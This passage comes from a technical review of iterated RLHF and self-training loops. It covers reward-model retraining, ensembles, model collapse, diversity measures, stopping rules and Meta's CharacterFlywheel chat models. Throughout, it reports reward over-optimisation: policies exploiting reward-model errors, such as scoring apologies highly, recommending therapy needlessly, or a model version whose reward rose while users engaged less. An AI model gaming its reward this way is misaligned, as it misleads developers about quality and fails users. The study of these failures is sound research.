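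The other question is how far a given number of comparisons lets a policy go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ nats:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers, and $p$ measures how often an answer to one prompt is relevant to another. Increasing the divergence beyond $K = \log(1+2pM)$ cannot raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by at most 0.69 nats. Increasing the number from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by 11% if $p$ is 1, and by 32% if $p$ is 0.001.

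Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$). They picked the best $N$ using the gold scores, which a real project cannot do.

The theorem assumes that the pairs to be labelled are fixed before any labels arrive. A growing-batch loop can benefit from breaking this assumption, because it uses each round's policy and reward model to help choose which pairs annotators compare next.

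### Weekly comparisons on fresh models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected human comparisons from successive models for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two answers at each turn. The helpfulness data consisted of 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from models that mostly showed the best of 16 samples, and 22,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team updated those policies about once a week for roughly five weeks.

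The team collected the last set because the reward model, though well calibrated on ordinary answers, was less accurate when both answers scored highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few of them. At each update, the team added the new comparisons to all the old ones, trained a new reward model and then trained a new policy against it. They worried that trained policies give less varied answers, so they deployed several versions to crowdworkers at once.

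The final reward model scored the new answers higher than the earlier ones, and many more of them lay in the upper tail of the score distribution. Ranking them remained difficult. The model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the initial model, 70% from the best-of-16 models and 67% from the newest policies.

To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 initial comparisons, and the other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons drawn evenly from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A third of the second reward model's data came from best-of-16 sampling, so the experiment supports labelling better answers in general but doesn't show that weekly updates are the right frequency. Crowdworkers' preferences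 were still weaker than the reward model predicted.

Their harmlessness data shows that even fresh comparisons can include too few high-quality replies. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two, which made the conversation more harmful as it continued. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of very good replies to harmful requests. Early policies over-optimised the reward model and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

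### Four simulated rounds

Bai and colleagues ran one version of the loop, while Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared many in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using much smaller models. The policy had 410 million parameters and most reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the comparisons in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for every version except one, which used four.

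The first choice was how to use comparisons from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on all of them worked best, especially for policies 50 to 200 nats from the initial policy. Training on only the newest set, or on a sample from all rounds the size of one round's set, worked less well, but still far better than stopping after one round. The gold scores of first-round policies collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats, while those of fourth-round policies stayed above zero with all three methods.

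Part of the advantage of pooling probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to learn much at all. But the newest-only version also improved greatly, without ever having more than one round's worth of data, so the freshness of the comparisons mattered too.

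Combining the reward models themselves was less useful. Averaging the scores or the weights of the models from all rounds gave about the same result as using only the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the pooled version by round four.

The starting point of each round's policy made a large difference:

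| Start of each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned model | Most robust, but repeats the optimisation every time |
| The previous round's policy | Over-optimised again in round two and did not recover; mean gold score not above zero in rounds three and four |
| A weighted average of the previous policy's weights and those it started from | Improved steadily on average, but badly over-optimised seeds did not recover |

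A better reward model can correct the next update but apparently can't easily reverse the damage from the previous one. The policy that continued from round to round had also lost much of its variety, so it had fewer good answers to reinforce. The practical response to over-optimisation is therefore to return to an earlier checkpoint rather than rely on new comparisons to repair the policy.

For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. The gap between the small reward models' scores and the gold scores narrowed each round but never closed. Even in round four, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence.

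The advice to pool comparisons and start again from the original model is the most likely to carry over to large models, since Bai and colleagues did both with a 52-billion-parameter model and human annotators, though they didn't test the alternatives. The flattening after three rounds is much less likely to carry over. It depends on the number of comparisons per round, the length of training and the size of the reward model, and moving from 70 to 160 million parameters was enough to change how well some methods did. The simulated annotator was also perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

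A filtering loop may also run into problems more slowly. If the policy fits the kept samples exactly, three rounds that each keep the top 1% move it a KL distance of only about 14 nats, far less than the 200 nats at which Wolf and colleagues saw first-round policies collapse. This is weak evidence, because KL distances don't compare well across methods, and the translation loop of He and colleagues went wrong using only best-of-8 filtering.

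### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

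$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

To imitate human disagreement, 25% of the labels were flipped. With best-of-N, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its reward models prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, while using the plain mean did not. All three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

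Ensembles look less effective on real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models with five random seeds each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, models from a different pretraining run scored its choices much lower than models from the same run did. Ensembles built from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

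Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. Summaries became too short when the model was rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when it was rewarded for general quality, and chat answers began to repeat stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that ensembles can remove independent errors but not shared ones.

In the earlier example, with one reward model and $s = 1$, the kept answers had an average quality of 1.88. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 2.43. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it only to 2.11, and averaging a hundred raises it to 2.17. Averaging two models with different pretraining may therefore improve the kept answers more than averaging ten models with the same pretraining.

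The arbitrary offsets in the scores differ between reward models, which can make the lowest score in an ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero. A growing-batch loop can also subtract each model's average score for a prompt's answers before combining the models' scores.

### Getting more from each comparison

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a 9-billion-parameter model and asked for a comparison of the pair whose winner an ensemble disagreed about most. The ensemble's 100 small output networks sat on top of one shared reward model and added less than 5% to its parameters. For a question about sentiment, the method chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive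 sentiment".

Combined with updates after every 64 comparisons, this needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of 200,000 collected in advance. The headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is extrapolated to a million labels. A reward model again provided the labels. Asghari and colleagues also ran a growing-batch version that refreshed the policy every 25,600 comparisons. It beat collecting everything in advance, but it had not yet refreshed the policy at 20,000 comparisons, so rounds need to be shorter when there are few labels.

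If there is no budget for new labels, developers can reweight old comparisons towards the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each comparison's loss by the importance weights of both its answers. They show that if the reward network can't represent human preferences exactly, then without a correction, even unlimited comparisons from the old policy can produce the wrong reward model for the new one. On summarisation, their full method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a gold model.

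The weights themselves seem to account for little of this gain. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so even a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times more likely counted at most 11% extra. In a single-seed test, one retraining gained 9 points over PPO, and 8 of those came from moving the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. Reweighting is easy enough to try, but it adds no information about answers that nobody compared.

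*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states so that it can adapt during training. As an example of the problem, the paper describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

### A procedure for each round

The experiments support the general approach in the following procedure, but the exact numbers are judgement calls, and a project should adjust them based on its own measurements.

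1. **Collect new comparisons before training on a new batch.** Sample them from the latest policy, on prompts like those it will train on. About half should involve answers that the filter would keep, since those are the ones that change the policy. Some of these should face ordinary answers to the same prompt, so that annotators can expose a popular flaw. A quarter can be pairs on which reward models disagree, and the rest random. Disagreement alone is not a sufficient guide, because it misses every error that the models share.

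2. **Label a few thousand pairs per round.** The first reward model needs well over 2,000. Bai and colleagues averaged about 4,400 a week from their newest policies. Fewer will do if the existing reward model ranks the new pairs as well as a retrained one does, which 500 held-out pairs can show to within about 4 percentage points.

3. **Pool the comparisons and retrain from the same pretrained checkpoint.** Keep all the old data unless the labelling instructions have changed. Record the round of each comparison and report accuracy separately for each one, because the newest round is a shrinking share of the total and its errors can disappear in the average.

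4. **Rescore the stored answers.** The new reward model has a different scale, so old scores and thresholds no longer apply. Answers that passed the old filter and fail the new one are worth reading, because many of them will contain the flaw that the new comparisons corrected.

5. **Test the new policy against both the previous one and the original model.** Some 400 human comparisons on held-out prompts give a win rate to within 5 points. The reward model also predicts a win probability for each pair. If it predicts 73% on average and people choose the new answer 60% of the time, only about 0.4 of every point of apparent gain is real.

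6. **If people's preference falls while the score rises, discard the round's policy.** Keep its answers, though. They are the most useful material for the next comparisons.

Between human tests, a second reward model is a cheaper way to check the first. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the language model with one and measured it with the other. The two reward models agreed early in training but disagreed more at higher scores. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest building the second one on a different pretrained model, since two models with the same pretraining will overrate many of the same answers. Even then, both learn the habits of the same annotators. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for instance, often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

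These checks stay independent only if nobody optimises against them. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints by the second reward model's score optimises against that model, so it favours checkpoints the model overrates as well as good ones. The project should therefore keep one set of prompts and annotators out of training and checkpoint selection, and use it only to evaluate the policy it intends to release.

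## How many rounds to run, and what to carry over

Each round produces an improved policy and a batch of selected answers. The next training run can continue from that policy or start again from the original model, and it can keep the old answers in the training set or replace them with new ones. The loop should often end before the reward levels off.

### What each extra round adds

Much of the early evidence comes from *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the policy generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. An automatic checker marked the solutions, and the team kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set.

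Maths accuracy rose over three rounds, although the gains after the first were small. On code, most of the gain came from the first round. Further rounds made the model worse on both similar problems and HumanEval, a separate benchmark, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily. The team suspects overfitting, because the code set was about a third the size of the maths set.

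A single round with more data was slightly less accurate than several ordinary rounds. The team sampled three times the usual number of maths solutions from the original model and trained on them once, which gave 40.3% accuracy. Two ordinary rounds gave 41.0% with fewer samples, and three gave 41.9%. This agrees with the theory of repeated selection, but a gap of 1.6 points between single runs is weak evidence. In another test, accuracy fell slightly when the team doubled the number of training problems, which they attributed to variance between runs.

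Costello and colleagues ran four rounds on school maths with a 2-billion-parameter model, training on 2,000 of its newest correct solutions each time.

| Rounds | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

With 500 test problems, the last two gains in pass@1 are hard to distinguish from noise. After the first round, the number of problems solved within 20 attempts rose only from 415 to 416, so the later rounds mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

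Other loops level off at about the same point. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that self-improvement without new information typically saturates after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. Drawing more samples seems to have little effect on this plateau. With vision-language models, *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found that 16 samples per prompt beat 4 by 3.89 points after one round but trailed by 0.39 after five.

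One likely cause is that hard prompts drop out of the training data, as they do under a global threshold, so each policy trains mostly on what the last one did well. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) calls this "tail narrowing". Where every sample had failed, adding a reference solution improved results at every sampling budget in its comparison. In early experiments, the ReST-EM team tried a simpler fix, showing the model the correct final answer and asking for a solution, but this produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

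The figure of two or three rounds therefore applies to a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scorer. New prompts or new human comparisons can justify more rounds.

### Continue from the last policy or start again

If training fit the chosen answers exactly, the starting point would not matter, because the same answers would always produce the same policy. In practice, training also changes behaviour on other prompts. These side effects accumulate when each round continues from the previous policy, while a restarted policy has only those of a single training run.

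The ReST-EM experiments fit this account. With one PaLM 2 model, continuing and restarting gave similar results on the programming problems used for training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting was the most robust choice in their simulated preference loop.

Continuing from the previous round's weights takes less compute, and the iterative DPO recipe of Dong and colleagues did so with no visible loss of quality. Some recent loops also carry weights over, including the one in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which generates new problems each round and removes any that duplicate earlier ones. However, for likelihood training on a small filtered set, sampling often takes more compute than fine-tuning, so restarting adds little to the total. Restarting is the better default when the model has to keep skills that the training prompts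 don't cover.

Restarting from the original weights each round does not undo a loss of variety, because the training answers carry it forward. In *Break Step* (2026), models with 1 to 4 billion parameters wrote continuations of 4,200 prompts each generation. A quality filter kept 2,100 of them, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those. The models still lost lexical diversity, some much faster than others. The runs reused the same random seed each generation, which may have made the loss worse, and using a new seed each round takes no extra compute.

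### Keep the old answers or replace them

Meta's experience with Llama 2-Chat is the best-known argument for keeping old answers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. The team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the early versions and added PPO later. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its answers.

Up to V3, the team trained each version only on the best answers from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team then added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. The evidence is well informed but anecdotal, because the team noticed the problem by reading outputs and the paper gives no figures.

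The skill may have disappeared because each new version started from the base model, so V3 could learn V1's skills only from V2's selected answers. If those contained few good rhymes, nothing else would have taught V3 to rhyme. A policy that continues from the last round can also keep skills in its weights, but not reliably. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that training on new synthetic data can overwrite earlier skills.

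*EVO-WAM* (2026), which trains models that generate video and actions, starts each round from the previous round's model and trains it on all the data verified so far, mixed with the original training data.

| | Newest answers only | Earlier answers as well |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original model | ReST-EM and early Llama 2-Chat: few side effects, but skills missing from the newest batch can vanish | Later Llama 2-Chat: best protection for old skills, longest training runs |
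| Continue from the last policy | Costello and colleagues: cheapest, but side effects add up | *EVO-WAM*: old skills have two routes, but side effects still add up |

### The model-collapse argument

A more general worry is that models trained on their predecessors' output degrade over the generations, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare kinds of output disappear first. Eventually the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

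Chance alone can cause this. A model that exactly fits a batch without a rare answer never produces that answer again, as with answer C in the earlier three-answer example. Other answers disappear in the same way until only one remains, and it may not be a good one.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's mean perplexity from 115 to 34. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, the models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When they kept 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Unlike in a growing-batch loop, they did not filter the generated text, and they produced it with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably narrows the output faster than random sampling.

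#### Accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that datasets usually grow in practice. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, generated a new dataset from each model, and either replaced the old data or added to it. The loss on real stories rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

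For linear regression, they could calculate the effect. With $T$ samples per generation, $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the test error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Generation $i$ supplies $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms over all generations never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$.

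The original data is essential to this result. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow but filled it entirely with the newest model's output, the error still grew without limit, in proportion to $\log n$. Even with accumulation, image models' error rose slowly, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Accumulating data has a drawback that this analysis leaves out, because its models are trained only to reproduce the original data, whereas a growing-batch loop is meant to improve the policy. Suppose each round's selected answers score $g$ above the current policy's average, and the next policy fits all the stored batches equally well. In round $t$, the newest batch is only $1/t$ of the data, so the round raises the policy's mean reward by $g/t$ instead of $g$.

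| Rounds | Error, replacing | Error, accumulating | Gain, replacing | Gain, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $g$ | $g$ |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 | $3g$ | $1.83g$ |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | $5g$ | $2.28g$ |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | $10g$ | $2.93g$ |

Training on the pooled answers from every round slows both drift and improvement. Bringing back only the best old answers, as the Llama 2 team did, avoids much of the loss in improvement. A reasonable starting point is to fill about a quarter of the training set with these answers, after rescoring them with the current reward model. That share is a judgement call, and no experiment cited here tests it.

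#### Filtering with an outside signal

A filter can also prevent collapse if it brings in information that the generator lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a two-class problem in which a model labels the data and a verifier decides which examples to keep. Let $\phi$ be the share of correct labels that it keeps and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

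$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it. The condition amounts to saying that the kept data must contain more right labels than wrong ones. Suppose a generator is wrong 80% of the time and a verifier keeps 90% of its correct labels and 10% of its wrong ones. The threshold $p_\star$ is 90%, and 69% of the kept labels are right. Without a filter, the threshold would be 50%.

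Real tasks have no such sharp switch, but $p_\star$ still tracked the results. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to compute matrix eigenvalues, then trained new models on its output. Even with 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original dataset, the new model was worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Developers can estimate $p_\star$ before any training by having people label a few hundred generated answers.

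A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. On news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama 2 itself produced a model better than the generator. Both models kept the summaries to which they assigned the highest probability, so the result is little evidence of how well Llama 3 would judge answers by reading and comparing them.

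Those experiments cover one generation. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many generations in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* and proved that, for linear regression, repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

This explains how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.5, and a model starts at −2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to −0.75, −0.13, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.42. It is most accurate after two rounds, and every later round makes it worse. In a preference loop, the verifier is the reward model, and retraining it on new comparisons moves the point the policy is approaching.

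Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in practice. An image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with a strong verifier, but with weak ones it levelled off early or got worse. A language model improved at summarisation early in a 15-round run and then stabilised, while a version trained without the filter stayed near its initial score. The filter and the test both measured word overlap with human summaries, so the summarisation experiment could not have revealed a bias in that measure.

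These results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows over the generations, while Feng and colleagues mean a model that is worse than the one that generated its training data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) defines collapse by long-run error. A filtered loop can avoid collapse in all three senses and still lose its rare outputs, as the theory of repeated selection predicts.

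### Measuring variety

A policy can lose variety while becoming more accurate, so an accuracy score or a reward cannot show the loss. When Costello and colleagues trained on 2,000 unfiltered solutions, pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 45.1% while pass@20 fell from 76.0% to 71.6%.

Pass@k is the most useful measure where a checker exists. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one prompt is

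$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 32 sampled answers are correct, pass@8 is 70%. Averaged over prompts, pass@8 distinguishes policies that have the same success rate on a single attempt. A policy that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@8 of 50%.

Preference training needs other measures as well, because many different answers can be good.

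| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | Share of prompts with a good answer among $k$ | Can rise with accuracy while answers grow more alike |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Depends heavily on topic and temperature |
| Distinct trigrams | Different three-word sequences divided by all of them | Falls with length, and nonsense scores well |
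| Effective number of answers | Group answers by meaning, then take $e$ to the power of the groups' entropy | Depends on the grouping |

For example, 16 answers split evenly among four meanings have an effective number of 4. If 13 answers share one meaning and the other three each have a meaning of their own, the effective number falls to 2.0, although there are still four meanings.

These measurements all need the same prompts, sampling temperature and answer length each time. It also helps to compare answers to different prompts, since a policy may give every user the same opening and headings.

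A model may lose output diversity before the growing-batch loop starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared related lines of models and found that one lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another during DPO. In one line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school maths. Measuring the starting model's diversity is therefore necessary to tell how much the loop itself removed.

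Training does not inevitably reduce useful variety. After ReST-EM training, the larger PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than before at every $k$ tested, though the gain was generally largest for a single attempt.

Selection can preserve some variety. *DIVE* (2025) selects for diversity and kept more of it than a plain loop on six measures, with the gap widening over the rounds. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, filtered by a measure that needs only the text:

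$$\hat H = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word $i$ that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetitive text has long matches, so its $\hat H$ is low.

Mitchell fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for six generations, each time on 40 of the 80 documents it had generated. Keeping the documents with the highest $\hat H$ led to 42% more distinct trigrams and 19% less repetition than keeping a random selection. Filtering by the model's own entropy brought no significant benefit, apparently because that entropy mostly reflected how familiar the topic was. Random words would score very well on $\hat H$, so in a preference loop it should be used only to choose among answers that have already passed the reward filter.

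The sampling temperature also needs checking every round, because a setting that suited the first round may produce too few different answers in later batches. For Llama 2-Chat after preference training, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

### A stopping rule

The training reward is not a reliable guide to when to stop, because in the ReST experiments it kept rising even though human raters preferred the policy from a single Grow step. The rule below uses human judgement and variety instead. Its thresholds are starting points, not established limits.

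1. **Before the first round,** set aside prompts that the loop will never train on. Record the original model's variety on them, its pass@k with $k$ equal to the number of samples per prompt in a Grow step, and its scores on a few skills outside the training prompts.

2. **After each round,** collect 400 blind human comparisons between the new policy and the best one so far. Accept the new policy if it wins at least 52.5%, counting a tie as half a win. If it is no better, it will still pass about 16% of the time. If its true win rate is 55%, it will fail about 16% of the time.

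3. **Check variety against the original model,** not just the previous round. A loss of 8% per round looks harmless but adds up to 34% over five rounds. Reject the policy if pass@k has clearly fallen or if the effective number of answers is down by more than a fifth, unless the task needs only one good answer.

4. **Read the outputs and retest the old skills.** No average score revealed Llama 2-Chat's trouble with rhymes. If a skill has declined, bring back earlier answers that show it and repeat the training.

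5. **After one rejected round, change something.** New comparisons, new prompts, reference solutions for unsolved prompts or a restart from the original model could all help. Another batch from the same set-up mostly adds noise.

6. **After two rejected rounds in a row, stop and keep the last accepted policy.** If both new policies truly had win rates of 55%, the human test would reject both only about 2.5% of the time.

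The human test does not need separate annotations. The Llama 2 team had both the old and new models write answers for the next set of annotations, so the comparisons trained the reward model and also showed whether the policy had regressed. The final test before release still needs prompts that no round has used.

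## Running the loop on live users

A company with a deployed product can run the loop on its own customers. Their conversations with one model supply the prompts for the next batch, and their reactions can supply scores. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account. It describes 15 successive models for social chat, which play characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how often people chat and how many messages they send. It built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more, three to six weeks apart, by March 2025.

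### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Each cycle starts with users' conversations with the current model. The team filters out private and unsafe material and uses an embedding model to find and remove near-duplicates. It then samples the remaining data to fixed proportions. At least 10% of the examples are the first turn of a conversation, and no single character supplies more than 3%.

**Collecting comparisons.** Trained annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two answers. Some work from stored conversations, and others chat with the character. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. In a separate task, annotators mildly provoke the character to see whether it breaks its instructions. The team drops pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does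 not learn to score answers by these features.

**Training the reward models.** The main reward models have 70 billion parameters and are trained on all the comparisons collected so far. They go out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September 2024 ranked 50% of October's live-chat pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Adding October's comparisons to the training data raised this to 64%. On stored conversations, the same update raised accuracy from 57% to 72%.

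Annotators often disagree about what is engaging, which can hide real progress. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair in one experiment. When the test used one of the three labels at random, training improved accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On test pairs where all three agreed, the same training improved it from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training only on unanimous pairs was no better than training on single labels, so extra annotators are more useful for the test set than for the training set.

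**Selecting answers.** For each prompt, the team picks the most suitable of several candidate models, including 405-billion-parameter ones that it does not deploy. It then applies best-of-N, keeping the highest-scoring answer only if it reaches a fixed minimum score. Scores were not comparable between prompts, because longer conversations got systematically lower ones. As a result, when the team looked for difficult prompts by their low average score, role-play and romantic prompts came up four times too often. It switched to choosing prompts whose answers vary most in score. The fixed minimum has the same weakness and probably discards too many long conversations.

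**Training the policy.** Each cycle fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B afresh on the selected answers, safety data, tool-use data and some of Llama's original training data. A short DPO stage then patches urgent safety and style problems. Next comes online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers to fixed conversation histories. This makes CharacterFlywheel a growing-batch loop with an online stage inside each cycle. CharacterFlywheel first used online DPO for this stage, then switched to GRPO, which raised engagement breadth by 1.5% in a direct comparison.

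In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new model while another group keeps the old one. Each group usually received 10% of the traffic, and the results covered seven days. *Breadth* is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages at all. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among those who engage at least once.

Depth can rise because less active users leave. If half the users send 2 messages and the other half send 20, depth is 11. A model that drives away everyone in the first half raises depth to 20, even though no one sends more messages. A gain in depth is therefore convincing only if breadth has not fallen.

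### Results after launch

The table shows each version's change in engagement in its A/B test, with approximate 95% margins of error. The win rates show how often the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's, on prompts from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
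| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

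Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Seven did increase depth, but only six increased both depth and breadth, and only four did so by more than the margin of error on each. Some of the gains also came from adding pictures. V9 let users ask for them, which accounts for its whole gain in breadth, and V10 began to offer them unprompted, which the team considers the main cause of that version's gain. V11, V13 and V14 are therefore the best evidence for the training loop.

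V12 is the clearest failure. Its reward-model win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic, and users engaged less. After concluding that V12 had over-optimised the reward model, the team set a ceiling of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal.

The ceiling doesn't fit the team's results very well. V11 and V14, two of the most successful versions, both exceeded it on user traffic. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14, and at most 6 for every other version. Neither rule is well established, because only one version failed, but a large gap is a good reason to read the new model's answers before releasing it.

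The loop also made characters better at following their instructions. Violations fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, as judged by a language model. Most of this drop came before the public launch, since V7 was already at 7.5%. The team credits annotators who labelled violations and rewrote the answers, so the result is weak evidence about training on live users. On a broader test set that also covered the later versions, violations fell from about 27% to 16%.

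Other skills declined. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% on competition maths and 86.0% on basic programming, while V14 scored 58.7% and 55.8%. That may be acceptable for a social character, but it would be a drawback in a general assistant.

### Recent conversations against older ones

Nie and colleagues also tested how much the age of the prompts matters. They trained two copies of one checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

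Both copies wrote fresh answers during training, so stale answers can't explain the difference. In a chat, however, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so an old conversation gives the new model prompts that an older model partly wrote.

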